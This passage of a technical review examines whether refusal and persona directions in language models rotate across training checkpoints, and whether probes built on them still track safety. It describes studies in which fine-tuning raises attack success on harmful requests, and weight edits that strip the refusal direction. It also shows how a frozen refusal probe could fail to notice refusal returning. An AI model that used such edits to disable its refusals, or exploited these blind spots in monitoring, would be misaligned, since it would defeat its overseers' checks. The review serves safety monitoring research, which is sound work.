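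They tried a light penalty throughout training (an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2). They also tried a strong penalty (1 or 2) for some extra epochs at the start, followed by ordinary fine-tuning, and then combined this with 1,000 added safety examples. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty | Strong early penalty | Strong early penalty and safety examples |
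|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

The penalties also brought the cosines closer to 1 in all three models. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the difference of means could still gain a component at right angles to the stored direction. Accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The safety examples account for only part of the results in the last column, since adding them without any penalty left attack success at 35.3% in Llama-2.

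The penalty reduced the turn and preserved much of the models' refusal, but this doesn't show that the turn had weakened refusal. The penalty also prevents a baseline shift, in which all prompts move towards the harmless side of the old direction. Such a shift could stop a model from refusing even if the direction didn't turn.

The penalty may also have worked just by making the models change less. When Du and colleagues kept the strong penalty on throughout training, the models gained less on the reasoning problems, which suggests that it restrained learning in general. A run with the same penalty on a random direction would have tested this explanation. Their comparison with SWAT is a partial substitute. SWAT is an earlier method that doesn't use the refusal direction and instead concentrates early learning in parts of the model where changes do less damage to safety. It did better than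 the strong early penalty in Llama-3, with an attack success rate of 31.4%, but worse in Llama-2 (27.8%) and much worse in Qwen2 (55.9%). Protecting the refusal direction is therefore not always the best way to preserve refusal.

Asif and Amiri made a similar case with several refusal directions at once. During fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the re-extracted set of directions moved steadily away from the original set while attack success rose. When they penalised the part of the activation changes that lay along the original directions, attack success stayed close to the original model's. This penalty, too, acts on movement along the original directions, whether or not that movement turns them.

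### Similar turns with opposite changes in behaviour

If turning the refusal direction weakened refusal, models whose directions had turned equally far should have become about equally unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested training methods that allow this comparison. Their set-up also resembles that of the developer with six checkpoints, because each model was fine-tuned in several rounds on new material.

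One study fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The study compared four kinds of training.

- Tasks only.
- Tasks and example replies. The model also learned to imitate replies to 500 extra prompts, of which 350 were harmful prompts with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts with helpful answers.
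- Tasks and output matching. The model saw the same 500 prompts and replies, but learned to reproduce the original model's scores for each possible next token.
- Tasks with both additions.

After each round, they re-extracted the refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, at layer 16 in Mistral and layer 12 in Llama. The table shows results after the last round, averaged over three task orders. Refusal is the share of 60 other harmful prompts that the model refused. Attack success is the share it fulfilled of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

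| Model and training | Cosine with original | Length of difference | Refusal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1 | 2.89 | 72% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 2.08 | 15% | 69.6% |
| Tasks and example replies | 0.718 | 2.44 | 99% | 1.0% |
| Tasks and output matching | 0.976 | 2.92 | 70% | 46.7% |
| Both additions | 0.960 | 2.85 | 94% | 7.1% |
| Llama, original | 1 | 2.77 | 97% | 5.8% |
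| Tasks only | 0.891 | 2.43 | 64% | 38.3% |
| Tasks and example replies | 0.827 | 2.51 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Tasks and output matching | 0.995 | 2.79 | 98% | 4.9% |
| Both additions | 0.992 | 2.76 | 95% | 1.4% |

Mistral's direction turned by about 43 degrees after training on the tasks alone and by about 44 degrees when the training included example replies, but the first model refused 15% of harmful prompts and the second refused 99%. In both Mistral and Llama, the model with the lowest cosine also had the lowest attack success. A cosine near 1 doesn't reliably indicate that a model refuses harmful requests either. Output matching kept Mistral's direction within 13 degrees of the original, but the new model still fulfilled about half of the harmful requests, as the original had.

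In the two models trained on tasks alone, a larger turn also did not come with a larger change in behaviour. Llama's direction turned less than Mistral's (27 degrees against 43), but its attack success rose more (33 percentage points against 18), though Llama had more room to get worse.

A frozen probe would have done no better, judging by the class gaps implied by the lengths and cosines in the table. In Mistral, the gap falls from 2.89 to about 1.5 after training on tasks alone and to about 1.8 with the example replies. In Llama, it falls from 2.77 to about 2.2 and 2.1, respectively. A developer watching this gap would have given nearly the same warning for a model that had largely stopped refusing and one that refused almost everything.

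The Mistral model that learned from example replies refused 66% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 13% for the original. A model that refuses so indiscriminately may well separate harmful from harmless prompts differently, so its direction may have turned because of a real change in how it treats them. The cosine shows that something changed, but not whether the model became more or less willing to help with harmful requests.

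The harmful prompts came from one public collection (OR-Bench) and the harmless ones from another (XSTest), so the direction may include differences in style between the collections. This could affect the size of each turn, but it wouldn't explain the main result, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same prompts for every model.

### Does the re-extracted direction still matter to the model?

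Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether each checkpoint's own refusal direction still affected its replies. They removed the direction from the activations while the checkpoint answered the 60 harmful prompts. For a direction $d$ of length one, removal replaces every activation $h$ with $h-(h\cdot d)\,d$, which has no component along $d$.

Removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama, 71% in the model with output matching, 65% in the model trained on tasks alone, and only 6% in the model that had learned from example replies. That last model refused every harmful prompt before the removal and nearly all of them afterwards. The effect had already dropped to 3% after its first round of training, and it was equally small in runs with three random seeds.

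Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that refusal in this model could depend on another single direction, on several directions, or on another layer. In any of these cases, the cosine of 0.827 compares a direction that largely controlled refusal in the original model with one that hardly affects it in the new model. A developer could easily misread that cosine as a moderate turn in "the refusal direction".

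The Mistral results are less clear. Removing the direction eliminated only 42% of refusals even in the original model, so the direction at layer 16 accounted for only part of the refusal behaviour. Removal eliminated 32% after training with output matching and 19% after training with example replies. After training on tasks alone, removal increased refusals by 29%, but this model refused only about nine of the 60 prompts before removal, so the increase is only two or three replies. In Gemma-2-9B, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested with one order of tasks, removal eliminated 15% of refusals after training with example replies and 59% after output matching, which agrees with the Llama results.

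### Different ways of teaching refusal

In Nguyen and colleagues' Llama and Qwen3 models, as in their Gemma models, similar refusal directions accompany different behaviour. In all three model families, training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions from plain imitation and ORPO stayed more similar to each other than either was to the direction from imitation with reasoning.

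The table shows attack success on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which disguise their purpose.

| Base model | Plain imitation | Imitation with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

The two kinds of imitation gave the most similar results in every model, even though their directions were less alike. ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data. It needs pairs of better and worse replies, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. The other methods used 20,000 prompts, only 4,000 of them from that dataset. Even so, the cosine is still a poor guide to behaviour, because whatever made the ORPO models safer didn't make their directions stand out.

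The re-extracted directions still affected behaviour in Gemma, but the size of the effect also differed between its three versions. Adding each version's own direction at the layers where it was strongest cut attack success from 36% to 17% in the model trained with reasoning, from 43% to 35% in the model trained by plain imitation, and hardly at all in the ORPO model, which already fulfilled only 3% of the requests.

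Nguyen and colleagues bootstrapped the 256 prompt pairs to check how stable each direction was. The cosines were above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen3 models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8. They measure sensitivity to the choice of prompts within one model, not change between models. Because bootstrapping overstates reliability, a cosine of 0.7 implies a reliability of about 0.57 at best, so small turns in those layers mean little.

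Behaviour also varies between identical runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one ORPO version of Gemma twice on the same 256 harmless prompts with the same settings, 18 replies changed from refusal to compliance. A difference of a few percentage points between two checkpoints may therefore have nothing to do with their directions.

### How much does reinforcement learning turn a direction?

Nabi measured the largest turn so far, an average cosine of 0.45 between directions from Qwen3-0.6B and those from a version trained further by reinforcement learning. Nabi concludes that the training preserved the information but changed the coordinates that encode it. The refitted probes' AUC of 1.00 is weak evidence that the information was preserved, since word counts alone did almost as well. The turn was small in the earliest layers, largest around layer 15 of 28, and smaller again towards the end.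 Comparing the weights of refitted classifiers gave almost the same average cosine, 0.445.

Nabi drew some of the reasoning problems, one of the two sets of texts, from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The later model was trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, so it may have learned to treat such problems in a new way. That would move the mean for that set and turn the direction without any general change of coordinates. But the activations did move generally. The average cosine between the two models' activations on the same text was 0.99 at layer 1 and 0.49 at layer 28.

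That second number is surprisingly low. Tsatsos's reinforcement-learning checkpoints had barely moved from their base models, and even DeepSeek's distillation left average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 at the layers Tsatsos used. It would be odd for reinforcement learning on school mathematics to move a model further than that, though it might do so in a very small model trained with a high learning rate.

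Another possible explanation is that the later checkpoint wasn't trained from the earlier one. Nabi describes the later one as the Qwen3-0.6B base model with further reinforcement learning, but took it from a public repository and makes no claim about how its creator trained it. Qwen has released two models of this size, one only pretrained and the other also trained for chat. If the reinforcement learning began from the chat model and Nabi compared the result with the pretrained one, the cosine of 0.45 would include the effect of Qwen's chat training. Comparing the later model's weights with those of both Qwen models should settle this, since the model it was trained from would probably be much closer.

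Even if the lineage is direct, the result comes from one small model and one training run. Nabi didn't score the old direction on the new model, compare control directions, or measure any change in behaviour. Together with Tsatsos's checkpoints, the result shows only that the turn after reinforcement learning can range from almost nothing to very large, so a developer who uses this kind of training has to measure the turn.

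### Turns during pretraining

A model changes far more during pretraining than during fine-tuning. Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. They used 1,000 harmful prompts in each of seven categories, such as violence and privacy violation, as the positive sets, and ordinary instructions as the negative set. They computed every direction at layer 15 because it worked best in the finished model.

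The directions fell into three groups, one from early and middle pretraining, one from late pretraining, and one from the chat models. Cosines were high within each group and lower between groups. The change from the pretrained model to the first chat model was especially large. Some of the other boundaries may be artefacts of checkpoint spacing, since early checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart and later ones 100,000.

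The directions for all seven categories turned at the same points in training, and the mean activation of the harmless prompts moved then too. Maruyama and Pace take this to mean that most of the turning came from changes to the whole representation rather than from anything the model learned about harm. That seems right, though all seven directions share the same negative set, which would make them move together to some extent anyway.

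The AUC results also show that a direction can score high just because the two sets of prompts use different words. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the directions scored above 0.9 even in the model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about harm. When Maruyama and Pace rewrote the test prompts with other vocabulary, the AUC of the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it became high only later in training. A researcher who used the original prompts would have concluded that the model could recognize harm almost fully before training began.

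They also scored old directions on later checkpoints, a test Nabi left out. Directions from the first 10,000 steps worked throughout pretraining but did much worse on the chat models. Directions from about 80,000 steps onwards kept working through to the finished model. These tests used the original prompts, so the directions probably kept working partly because they pick up vocabulary.

### Does an old direction still control the later model?

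Maruyama and Pace also added directions from several stages of training to the activations of the finished chat model, which normally refused about 32% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions were so long that they made the model's replies nonsensical, and rescaling them didn't give reliable control. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards changed the refusal rate predictably but modestly, and directions from the chat models changed it much more.

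Late pretraining directions therefore still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the chat model but had only a weak influence on its behaviour. The large turn between the pretrained and chat models may have weakened them. But chat training also teaches a model to refuse, so directions from before that training may always have been weak because they represent harmful content and not the decision to refuse. Maruyama and Pace found that pushing the model towards harmfulness could produce almost total refusal, while pushing it the other way reduced refusal only slightly. They conclude that refusal must also depend on something else.

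In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found a greater loss of steering control. They wrote 470 questions that invite common reasoning errors, such as ignoring base rates, and measured how often a model gave the tempting wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a bias direction at different strengths moved this rate smoothly between 31% and 69% on the three kinds of question where models were most vulnerable. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, the same procedure at four layers produced only small, irregular changes, of at most 5 percentage points at layer 31. A linear probe could still detect the bias distinction in that model's activations.

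Both models descend from Llama-3.1-8B as siblings, so this isn't a clean test of an old direction in a later checkpoint. Rotation could explain the failure if the direction came from the instruct model, but not if it came from a probe fitted on the distilled model itself. The push may also have been too weak for the distilled model, because Liu and Sreedhar didn't adjust its strength to each model. In one follow-up check, it hardly changed the distilled model's output probabilities. They claim only that a direction that steers one model can fail to steer a related one, even when the distinction can still be read from that model.

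Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, asked the question from the other side. They built the removal of the refusal direction into the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned the edited models, and checked whether refusal came back. The edit replaces each matrix $W$ that adds to the model's activations with

$$W'=W-d\,d^{\top}W,$$

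so that the matrix can no longer add anything along the refusal direction $d$. In the three Llama models they removed the direction completely. In the other two they removed it partially, with a strength chosen for each layer.

The edit cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned every weight on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about one reply in a thousand is a refusal. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, and the SOLAR model's rate returned to its original level. Yet on average, fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models had started refusing again without using the old direction.

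A developer relying on a frozen refusal probe would probably have missed this recovery. In the fully edited Llama models, nothing writes along $d$, so a probe that measures activations along $d$ would have scored every prompt near zero, even after fine-tuning, when refusal had risen from 1% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 8% to 63% in Llama-3.2-3B.

Glass and colleagues also report a cosine of 0.071 between the small change that fine-tuning made to the weights along $d$ and the weights that the edit had removed. The value is near zero, so even this small change wasn't a partial repair. This cosine doesn't measure how far the refusal direction rotated, which would require comparing refusal directions from two checkpoints.

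Recovery depended on the training. The average refusal rate was only 7% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gave the models a much weaker incentive to refuse. The datasets and settings also differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. Whether an edit along a direction survives training may also depend on the model. Glass and colleagues made a second edit that shortened replies, and the same fine-tuning on OpenOrca left it intact in the three Llama models but mostly or completely undid it in the other two.

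### Which links did anyone test by intervention?

In the work of both Du and colleagues and Asif and Amiri, larger turns correlate with weaker refusal over the course of training. Both groups also intervened with penalties, which show that limiting movement along the old refusal directions helps to preserve refusal. These experiments don't establish whether the benefit comes from less rotation, a smaller baseline shift or a general restraint on learning.

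Ruellan and Benavides-Prado broke the correlation by changing the training data. When they added a few hundred example replies, the direction in Mistral turned by almost the same amount, but the effect on safety reversed. So the correlation seems to hold for training that does nothing to maintain refusals, but a developer can't assume it holds when the training data includes safety examples, as it often does in practice.

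Removing or adding a direction tests only whether that direction influences one particular model. The direction influenced the original Llama but had almost no effect on the version trained on example replies. In the edited models of Glass and colleagues, refusal returned without the old direction, which shows that a later model doesn't need that direction to refuse. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a turn on behaviour.

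To test whether turning a direction changes behaviour, someone would have to turn it while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and it isn't obvious what that would mean. Later weights can compensate completely for a change of coordinates, so a turn can affect behaviour only to the extent that those weights fail to compensate for it. Comparing directions at a single layer doesn't measure how much they compensate.

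## What if the contrastive data no longer mean the same to the model?

Most of the refusal studies took activations from prompts alone, so every checkpoint processed the same text. Persona vectors come from activations on replies. A developer can store replies at checkpoint 0 and reuse them, so that only the model changes between checkpoints, or have each checkpoint write new ones, in which case the text may change too.

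### What a later model may do with the same instruction

A prompt might instruct the model to agree with whatever the user believes, then present a user who thinks the earth is flat. Checkpoint 0 obeys and says the user is right. Checkpoint 5 might instead do any of the following.

- It corrects the user, but warmly, because later training taught it that being agreeable means being tactful.
- It refuses, and explains that it won't pretend to agree.
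- It treats the instruction as a game and plays a flatterer with obvious relish.

Suppose the activations have four coordinates (flattery, warmth, refusal and acting a part) and the mean for the negative replies stays at zero, so the positive mean equals the difference of means. "Frozen gap" is the class gap along checkpoint 0's direction.

| What the model does when told to agree | Difference of means | Frozen gap | Cosine with checkpoint 0 | Replies that a sycophancy filter keeps |
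|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters (checkpoint 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 | Nearly all |
| Corrects tactfully | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.32 | Few |
| Refuses | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | None |
| Plays a flatterer | (4, 0, 0, 3) | 4 | 0.80 | Nearly all |

The model encodes flattery along the first coordinate in every row. The re-extracted direction turns only because the instruction now produces different replies (change E in the earlier example). None of the rows shows how often the model flatters users who haven't asked for it, and a model that refuses to flatter on command may still praise every business plan it reads.

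### How a filter can hide a fall in expression

Filtering replies by trait score keeps refusals out of the positive set, so the direction is more likely to still measure flattery. But it also discards evidence that the model has stopped doing what the prompt asks.

Suppose checkpoint 5 refuses 70 of the 100 positive prompts and flatters as it did before on the other 30. Without a filter, the difference of means is (1.2, 0, 2.1, 0), and its cosine with the old direction is 0.50. With a filter, only the 30 flattering replies remain, so the difference is again (4, 0, 0, 0) and the cosine is 1. The developer would see no change, although the model now obeys the instruction less than a third as often as before.

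Filtering also hides part of a gradual decline. If trait scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 and their mean falls from 70 to 40, a filter that keeps only replies scoring at least 50 will show the mean falling only from about 73 to 59. The share of replies that pass falls from 91% to 25%. The developer should therefore report this pass rate with every re-extracted direction, though it measures how readily the model shows the trait when asked, not how often it does so unasked.

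Discarding replies also makes the direction noisier. The earlier noise example had 4,096 coordinates and class means 10 standard deviations apart. If 100 replies of each kind remain at both checkpoints, the expected cosine between the two estimated directions is 0.55, even when the true direction hasn't turned. If only 30 positive replies remain at the later checkpoint, it is about 0.45. If the model obeys less often, the direction could therefore seem to have rotated slightly, even though the filter has removed every refusal.

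Storing checkpoint 0's replies avoids these problems, because checkpoint 5 no longer has to follow any instructions. However, checkpoint 5 then processes text that it might never write, so the direction shows how it distinguishes flattering text rather than how it produces it. Checkpoint 5 may also interpret the replies differently than checkpoint 0 did. If the later training data included many complaints about flattering chatbots, checkpoint 5 might associate the phrase "You're absolutely right!" more with a badly behaved AI than with a friendly speaker.

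### Persona directions during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues made the most detailed study of replies that change from checkpoint to checkpoint. They followed persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about Alex. In the positive description for sycophancy, Alex gives up any opinion as soon as someone disagrees, and a typical question is what Alex would say about a friend's business idea. The resulting direction therefore concerns a flatterer in a text, and only indirectly how the model itself treats a user.

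The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model either wrote incoherent text or didn't express the trait, so no replies passed the filter. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering for evil was almost as strong after about 12 billion tokens as it ever became, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

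The date of 0.22% is therefore the latest the directions could have formed, according to the study. A method that uses fixed texts doesn't have this limitation, but it can date the directions too early. Maruyama and Pace could compute harmfulness directions even in a model with random weights, where the directions could only reflect vocabulary.

At the earliest usable checkpoint, the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity then rose steadily. Directions at adjacent checkpoints were always similar, and they changed most between the early checkpoints.

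Despite this large angle, the early directions still worked on the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues added them to the model's activations, its replies showed more of the trait. Directions from later checkpoints had larger effects. In separate tests on five checkpoints, random directions of the same length and directions computed after shuffling the positive and negative labels had almost no effect. The real directions had 3 to 10 times the effect of these controls.

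A vector can have a cosine of 0.3 with the final direction and still steer the model. Its component along that direction is 30% of its length, and the study used strong pushes, often about half as long as the model's average activation. An early vector could therefore steer the later model through this shared component, even if the rest of the vector represents something else. This would also explain why later vectors work better, but the study didn't test it by removing the shared component.

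### Did "evil" and "sycophantic" keep their meaning?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the replies used for extraction, to find out what kinds of replies each direction averaged over. For evil, they used four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose pride is threatened, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. For sycophancy, they recorded whether a reply validated someone's emotions, avoided addressing a problem directly, or accepted a mistaken premise.

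The overall profiles were fairly stable. Threatened pride and idealism were always rare in the evil replies, as was emotional validation in the sycophantic ones. But sadism became more common early in pretraining, and indirectness declined throughout. A "sycophantic" direction from an early checkpoint therefore averages over more evasive replies than one from a late checkpoint, even though the prompts were identical.

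The study links these shifts to the turning of the directions because both happened over the same period. The timing suggests a connection, but many other things about the model were changing too. Sycophancy fits this explanation less well, because it was the only trait that stayed close to its starting point in the study's two-dimensional map of the directions, even though the share of indirect replies kept falling. The labels are also uncertain, since the human check of the evil categories included only six examples of sadism.

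Some of the early text also suggests that a high trait score meant something slightly different then. In one example from 21 billion tokens into training, the model had to continue a sentence about a manager who asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. With the sycophancy vector added, the model wrote about happy clients who loved Alex, but never had Alex praise the process. The grader gave this 79 out of 100 for sycophancy. Without the vector, the model had Alex say that the process was probably a good thing, which seems closer to flattery. This is only one example, but it shows how an early vector could raise a sycophancy score by making the text more cheerful.

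The choice of grader probably doesn't explain the cosine of 0.3. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each new direction had a cosine of at least 0.93 with the original. The way they elicited the trait mattered much more. In the final pretrained model, they extracted evil directions from descriptions of Alex, continued dialogues and short stories. These three directions had cosines of only 0.43 to 0.48 with one another.

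Yet these three directions had similar effects. Each raised the evil score on description, dialogue and story prompts, and eight of the nine increases were statistically significant. They did bring out different kinds of evil, with the dialogue direction, for example, producing more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism. Changing only how a model is prompted for evil can thus turn the direction by more than 60 degrees, so the 73-degree difference between the directions from the beginning and end of pretraining isn't clear evidence that the model's concept of evil changed. Noise may also have contributed to that difference, since fewer replies generally passed the filter at early checkpoints and the study doesn't report split-half agreement.

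The same study gives a reason for caution about comparisons after pretraining. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from each chat model and applied them to that model, the effects for evil, sycophancy and humour rose after the first stage of chat training. They think the traits had merely become easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell at the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

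### Which results held in a second model?

Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on different data, gave broadly similar results. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could already extract directions from its earliest public checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. The directions rotated less after that than in OLMo-3, probably because this checkpoint comes later in training. Directions extracted by eliciting evil in different ways again had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other.

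Sadism became more common during pretraining in Apertus, as it had in OLMo-3, but indirect sycophancy didn't decline, so that decline may be peculiar to OLMo-3. Evil directions extracted before Apertus had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens hardly steered the chat model, though early directions for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction extracted most of the way through pretraining will still control the finished model.

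### Reading the same words behind two framings

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a three-step extraction method that removes differences in what the model writes. The experiments use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and questions about medicine, finance, sports and code.

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. It reads this answer after a system prompt that presents the writer as dangerously reckless, and again after one that presents the writer as careful.
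3. The researcher averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading and subtracts one average from the other.

For an answer $y$ and framings $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, the result is

$$\delta=\bar h(y\mid p^{+})-\bar h(y\mid p^{-}).$$

Nadaf's code checks that the answer's tokens are identical in both readings, so the difference can't come from the content, length or style of the answers. A classifier that counted words separated Nabi's two sets of texts almost perfectly, but it would do no better than chance here. It also doesn't matter whether the model would obey the framing, because it writes the answer before seeing either framing.

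For the sycophancy example, the developer could store one neutral answer about the shape of the earth and run every checkpoint on it twice, once after a description of a flatterer and once after a description of a candid adviser. A later model that refuses to flatter would still process both texts, so refusals wouldn't shrink the positive set or bias it towards prompts that still elicit flattery.

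Nadaf notes that the two system prompts still contain different words and may differ in length, and records the average length difference. Activations on the answer may carry traces of the word "reckless" that have little to do with character. Nadaf also stresses that the method shows only that the model encodes what it has been told about the writer, not that it would act accordingly. Evidence about behaviour has to come from separate interventions.

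The meaning of a framing may also change between checkpoints. Checkpoint 5 may represent "a writer who always agrees" as a kind person, a fictional character or a test of its honesty. Fixing the answer removes changes in what the model writes, but not in how it represents the description. A neutral answer may also fit a framing badly. If the user claims that the earth is flat and the fixed answer is that it is round, the flatterer has contradicted the user, and the activations may partly reflect that mismatch.

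Nobody seems to have tried the method on a series of checkpoints. Nadaf extracted the directions from a single chat model and says the most valuable measurement still missing is to extract them from its base model, or from checkpoints saved during alignment training.

### How much do directions differ within one unchanged model?

The cosine between checkpoints is easier to judge if we know how far a direction moves when only the data change. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide such a scale for refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed 11 directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, each from 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 ordinary ones. The prompts to decline included requests for help with crimes, unfinished questions, requests that need abilities the model lacks, and questions that treat the model as a person. They used the same layer and token position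 for all 11 directions.

| What differs between the two directions | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample of prompts from the same source | 0.96 to 0.99 | 8° to 17° |
| Help with crimes, compared with hate speech | 0.92 | 24° |
| Harmful and harmless prompts from another dataset | about 0.70 | about 46° |
| Harmful requests, compared with requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 73° |
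| Unfinished questions, compared with prompts from XSTest | −0.06 | 94° |

When a source is small, the values for new samples are somewhat too high because the samples overlap. The hate-speech source contained only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14. Many of the other comparisons also used a common pool of ordinary prompts, which tends to raise the cosine, so the differences between kinds of refusal might have been larger with separate pools.

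The scale helps interpret some earlier results. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found cosines of 0.72 to 0.74 between the refusal directions of the original Mistral model and two fine-tuned versions. In Gemma, taking the prompts from another dataset turned the direction about as much, without any training. A turn of this size can therefore result from a moderate change in what the prompts evoke, even if the model encodes harm as before. This doesn't mean that the turn in Mistral was an artefact, because its prompts stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and layers, so a developer should build such a scale from checkpoint 0 of the model in question.

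Joad and colleagues checked whether the subject matter of the prompts explained the differences. Subject matter probably doesn't explain them, because each kind of refusal covered many subjects, and most subjects appeared under many kinds. They also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the subject the same but call for another kind of refusal. For example, they rewrote harmful prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities. Steering with the resulting direction raised the number of refusals that cited those limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller effects of the intended kind, and two had none. They compared these results with the model without steering, so it is hard to tell how much of each effect came from the rewriting.

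The same experiments show why successful steering is a weak test of a direction's meaning. At the strength used for Gemma, each of the 11 directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts and nearly as many harmless ones, but the reasons it gave differed. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal that the study classified cited the model's nature or limits. With the direction from unfinished questions, 76% said the request was unclear, even though the requests were harmful and easy to understand.

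If the developer counted only refusals, all of these directions would seem to measure the same thing. The same could happen with sycophancy. Suppose the direction from checkpoint 0 makes the model endorse false claims and the one from checkpoint 5 makes it warm and evasive. A grader with a broad definition of sycophancy might give high scores to both sets of replies. The developer would have to grade the kinds of sycophancy separately, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with the replies they used for extraction.

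### Level, calibration and meaning

Questionnaire researchers face a similar problem. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three types of change: a change in level, a recalibration of the scale, and a change in what the scale is about. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) defines all three.

- In alpha change, the level changes while the scale and the concept stay the same.
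- In beta change, people recalibrate part of the scale.
- In gamma change, people redefine the concept.

Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, illustrate alpha, beta and gamma change with ratings of managers. Beta change occurs when employees rate a behaviour 2 before a course and rate the identical behaviour 3 afterwards. Gamma change occurs when the course teaches them a new idea of what "peer leadership" is, which makes comparing the two ratings almost meaningless. A difference counts as alpha change only after the researcher has ruled out the other two.

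Statisticians now treat this as a question of measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire relates to the underlying trait in the same way on both occasions. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* tests for it by checking first that the same questions belong to the same underlying factors, then that each question has the same weight, and then that people move from one answer to the next at the same level of the trait. The researchers attribute a difference in average scores to a difference in quality of life only if all three hold.

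Golembiewski and colleagues used a method much like comparing re-extracted directions. They analysed the answers from before and after an intervention separately, then compared the resulting factor structures. Later researchers made this comparison with the coefficient of congruence, the cosine between two lists of factor weights. High congruence counted as evidence against gamma change. But Schmitt and colleagues report that, four years later, two of the procedure's originators still couldn't specify what beta change would look like under it. The cosine between trait directions has the same limitation, because it doesn't show why a direction turned.

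| Type of change | Example in a model | Frozen probe | Re-extracted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (level) | It flatters users more | Neutral score may rise | May not change |
| Beta (shifted scale) | All texts score higher, with no change in behaviour | Neutral score rises, class gap stays the same | Doesn't change |
| Beta (stretched scale) | The gap between flattering and candid text widens | Class gap grows | Grows longer, cosine stays at 1 |
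| Gamma (meaning) | The "agree" instruction evokes tact | Class gap usually shrinks | Turns |

Bedeian and colleagues offer a correction for beta change. They ask people to rate both how things are and how they would ideally be. They assume that a change in ideal ratings can't be alpha change, so they fit a straight line, $Y=a+bX$, from the old ideal ratings to the new ones. An $a$ other than 0 indicates a shift in the scale, and a $b$ other than 1 indicates a change in its intervals. A weak correlation between old and new ideal ratings suggests gamma change, among other problems.

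Stored texts could serve as the ideal ratings, because a stored reply can't become more flattering. Suppose three stored replies score 0, 2 and 4 on the frozen probe at checkpoint 0, and 1, 4 and 7 at checkpoint 5. The line from old scores to new ones has intercept $a=1$ and slope $b=1.5$. If the model's own new replies average 4 at checkpoint 5, they average $(4-1)/1.5=2$ on the old scale. If the model's replies also averaged 2 at checkpoint 0, the apparent rise from 2 to 4 is entirely recalibration.

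### Where the comparison with questionnaires fails

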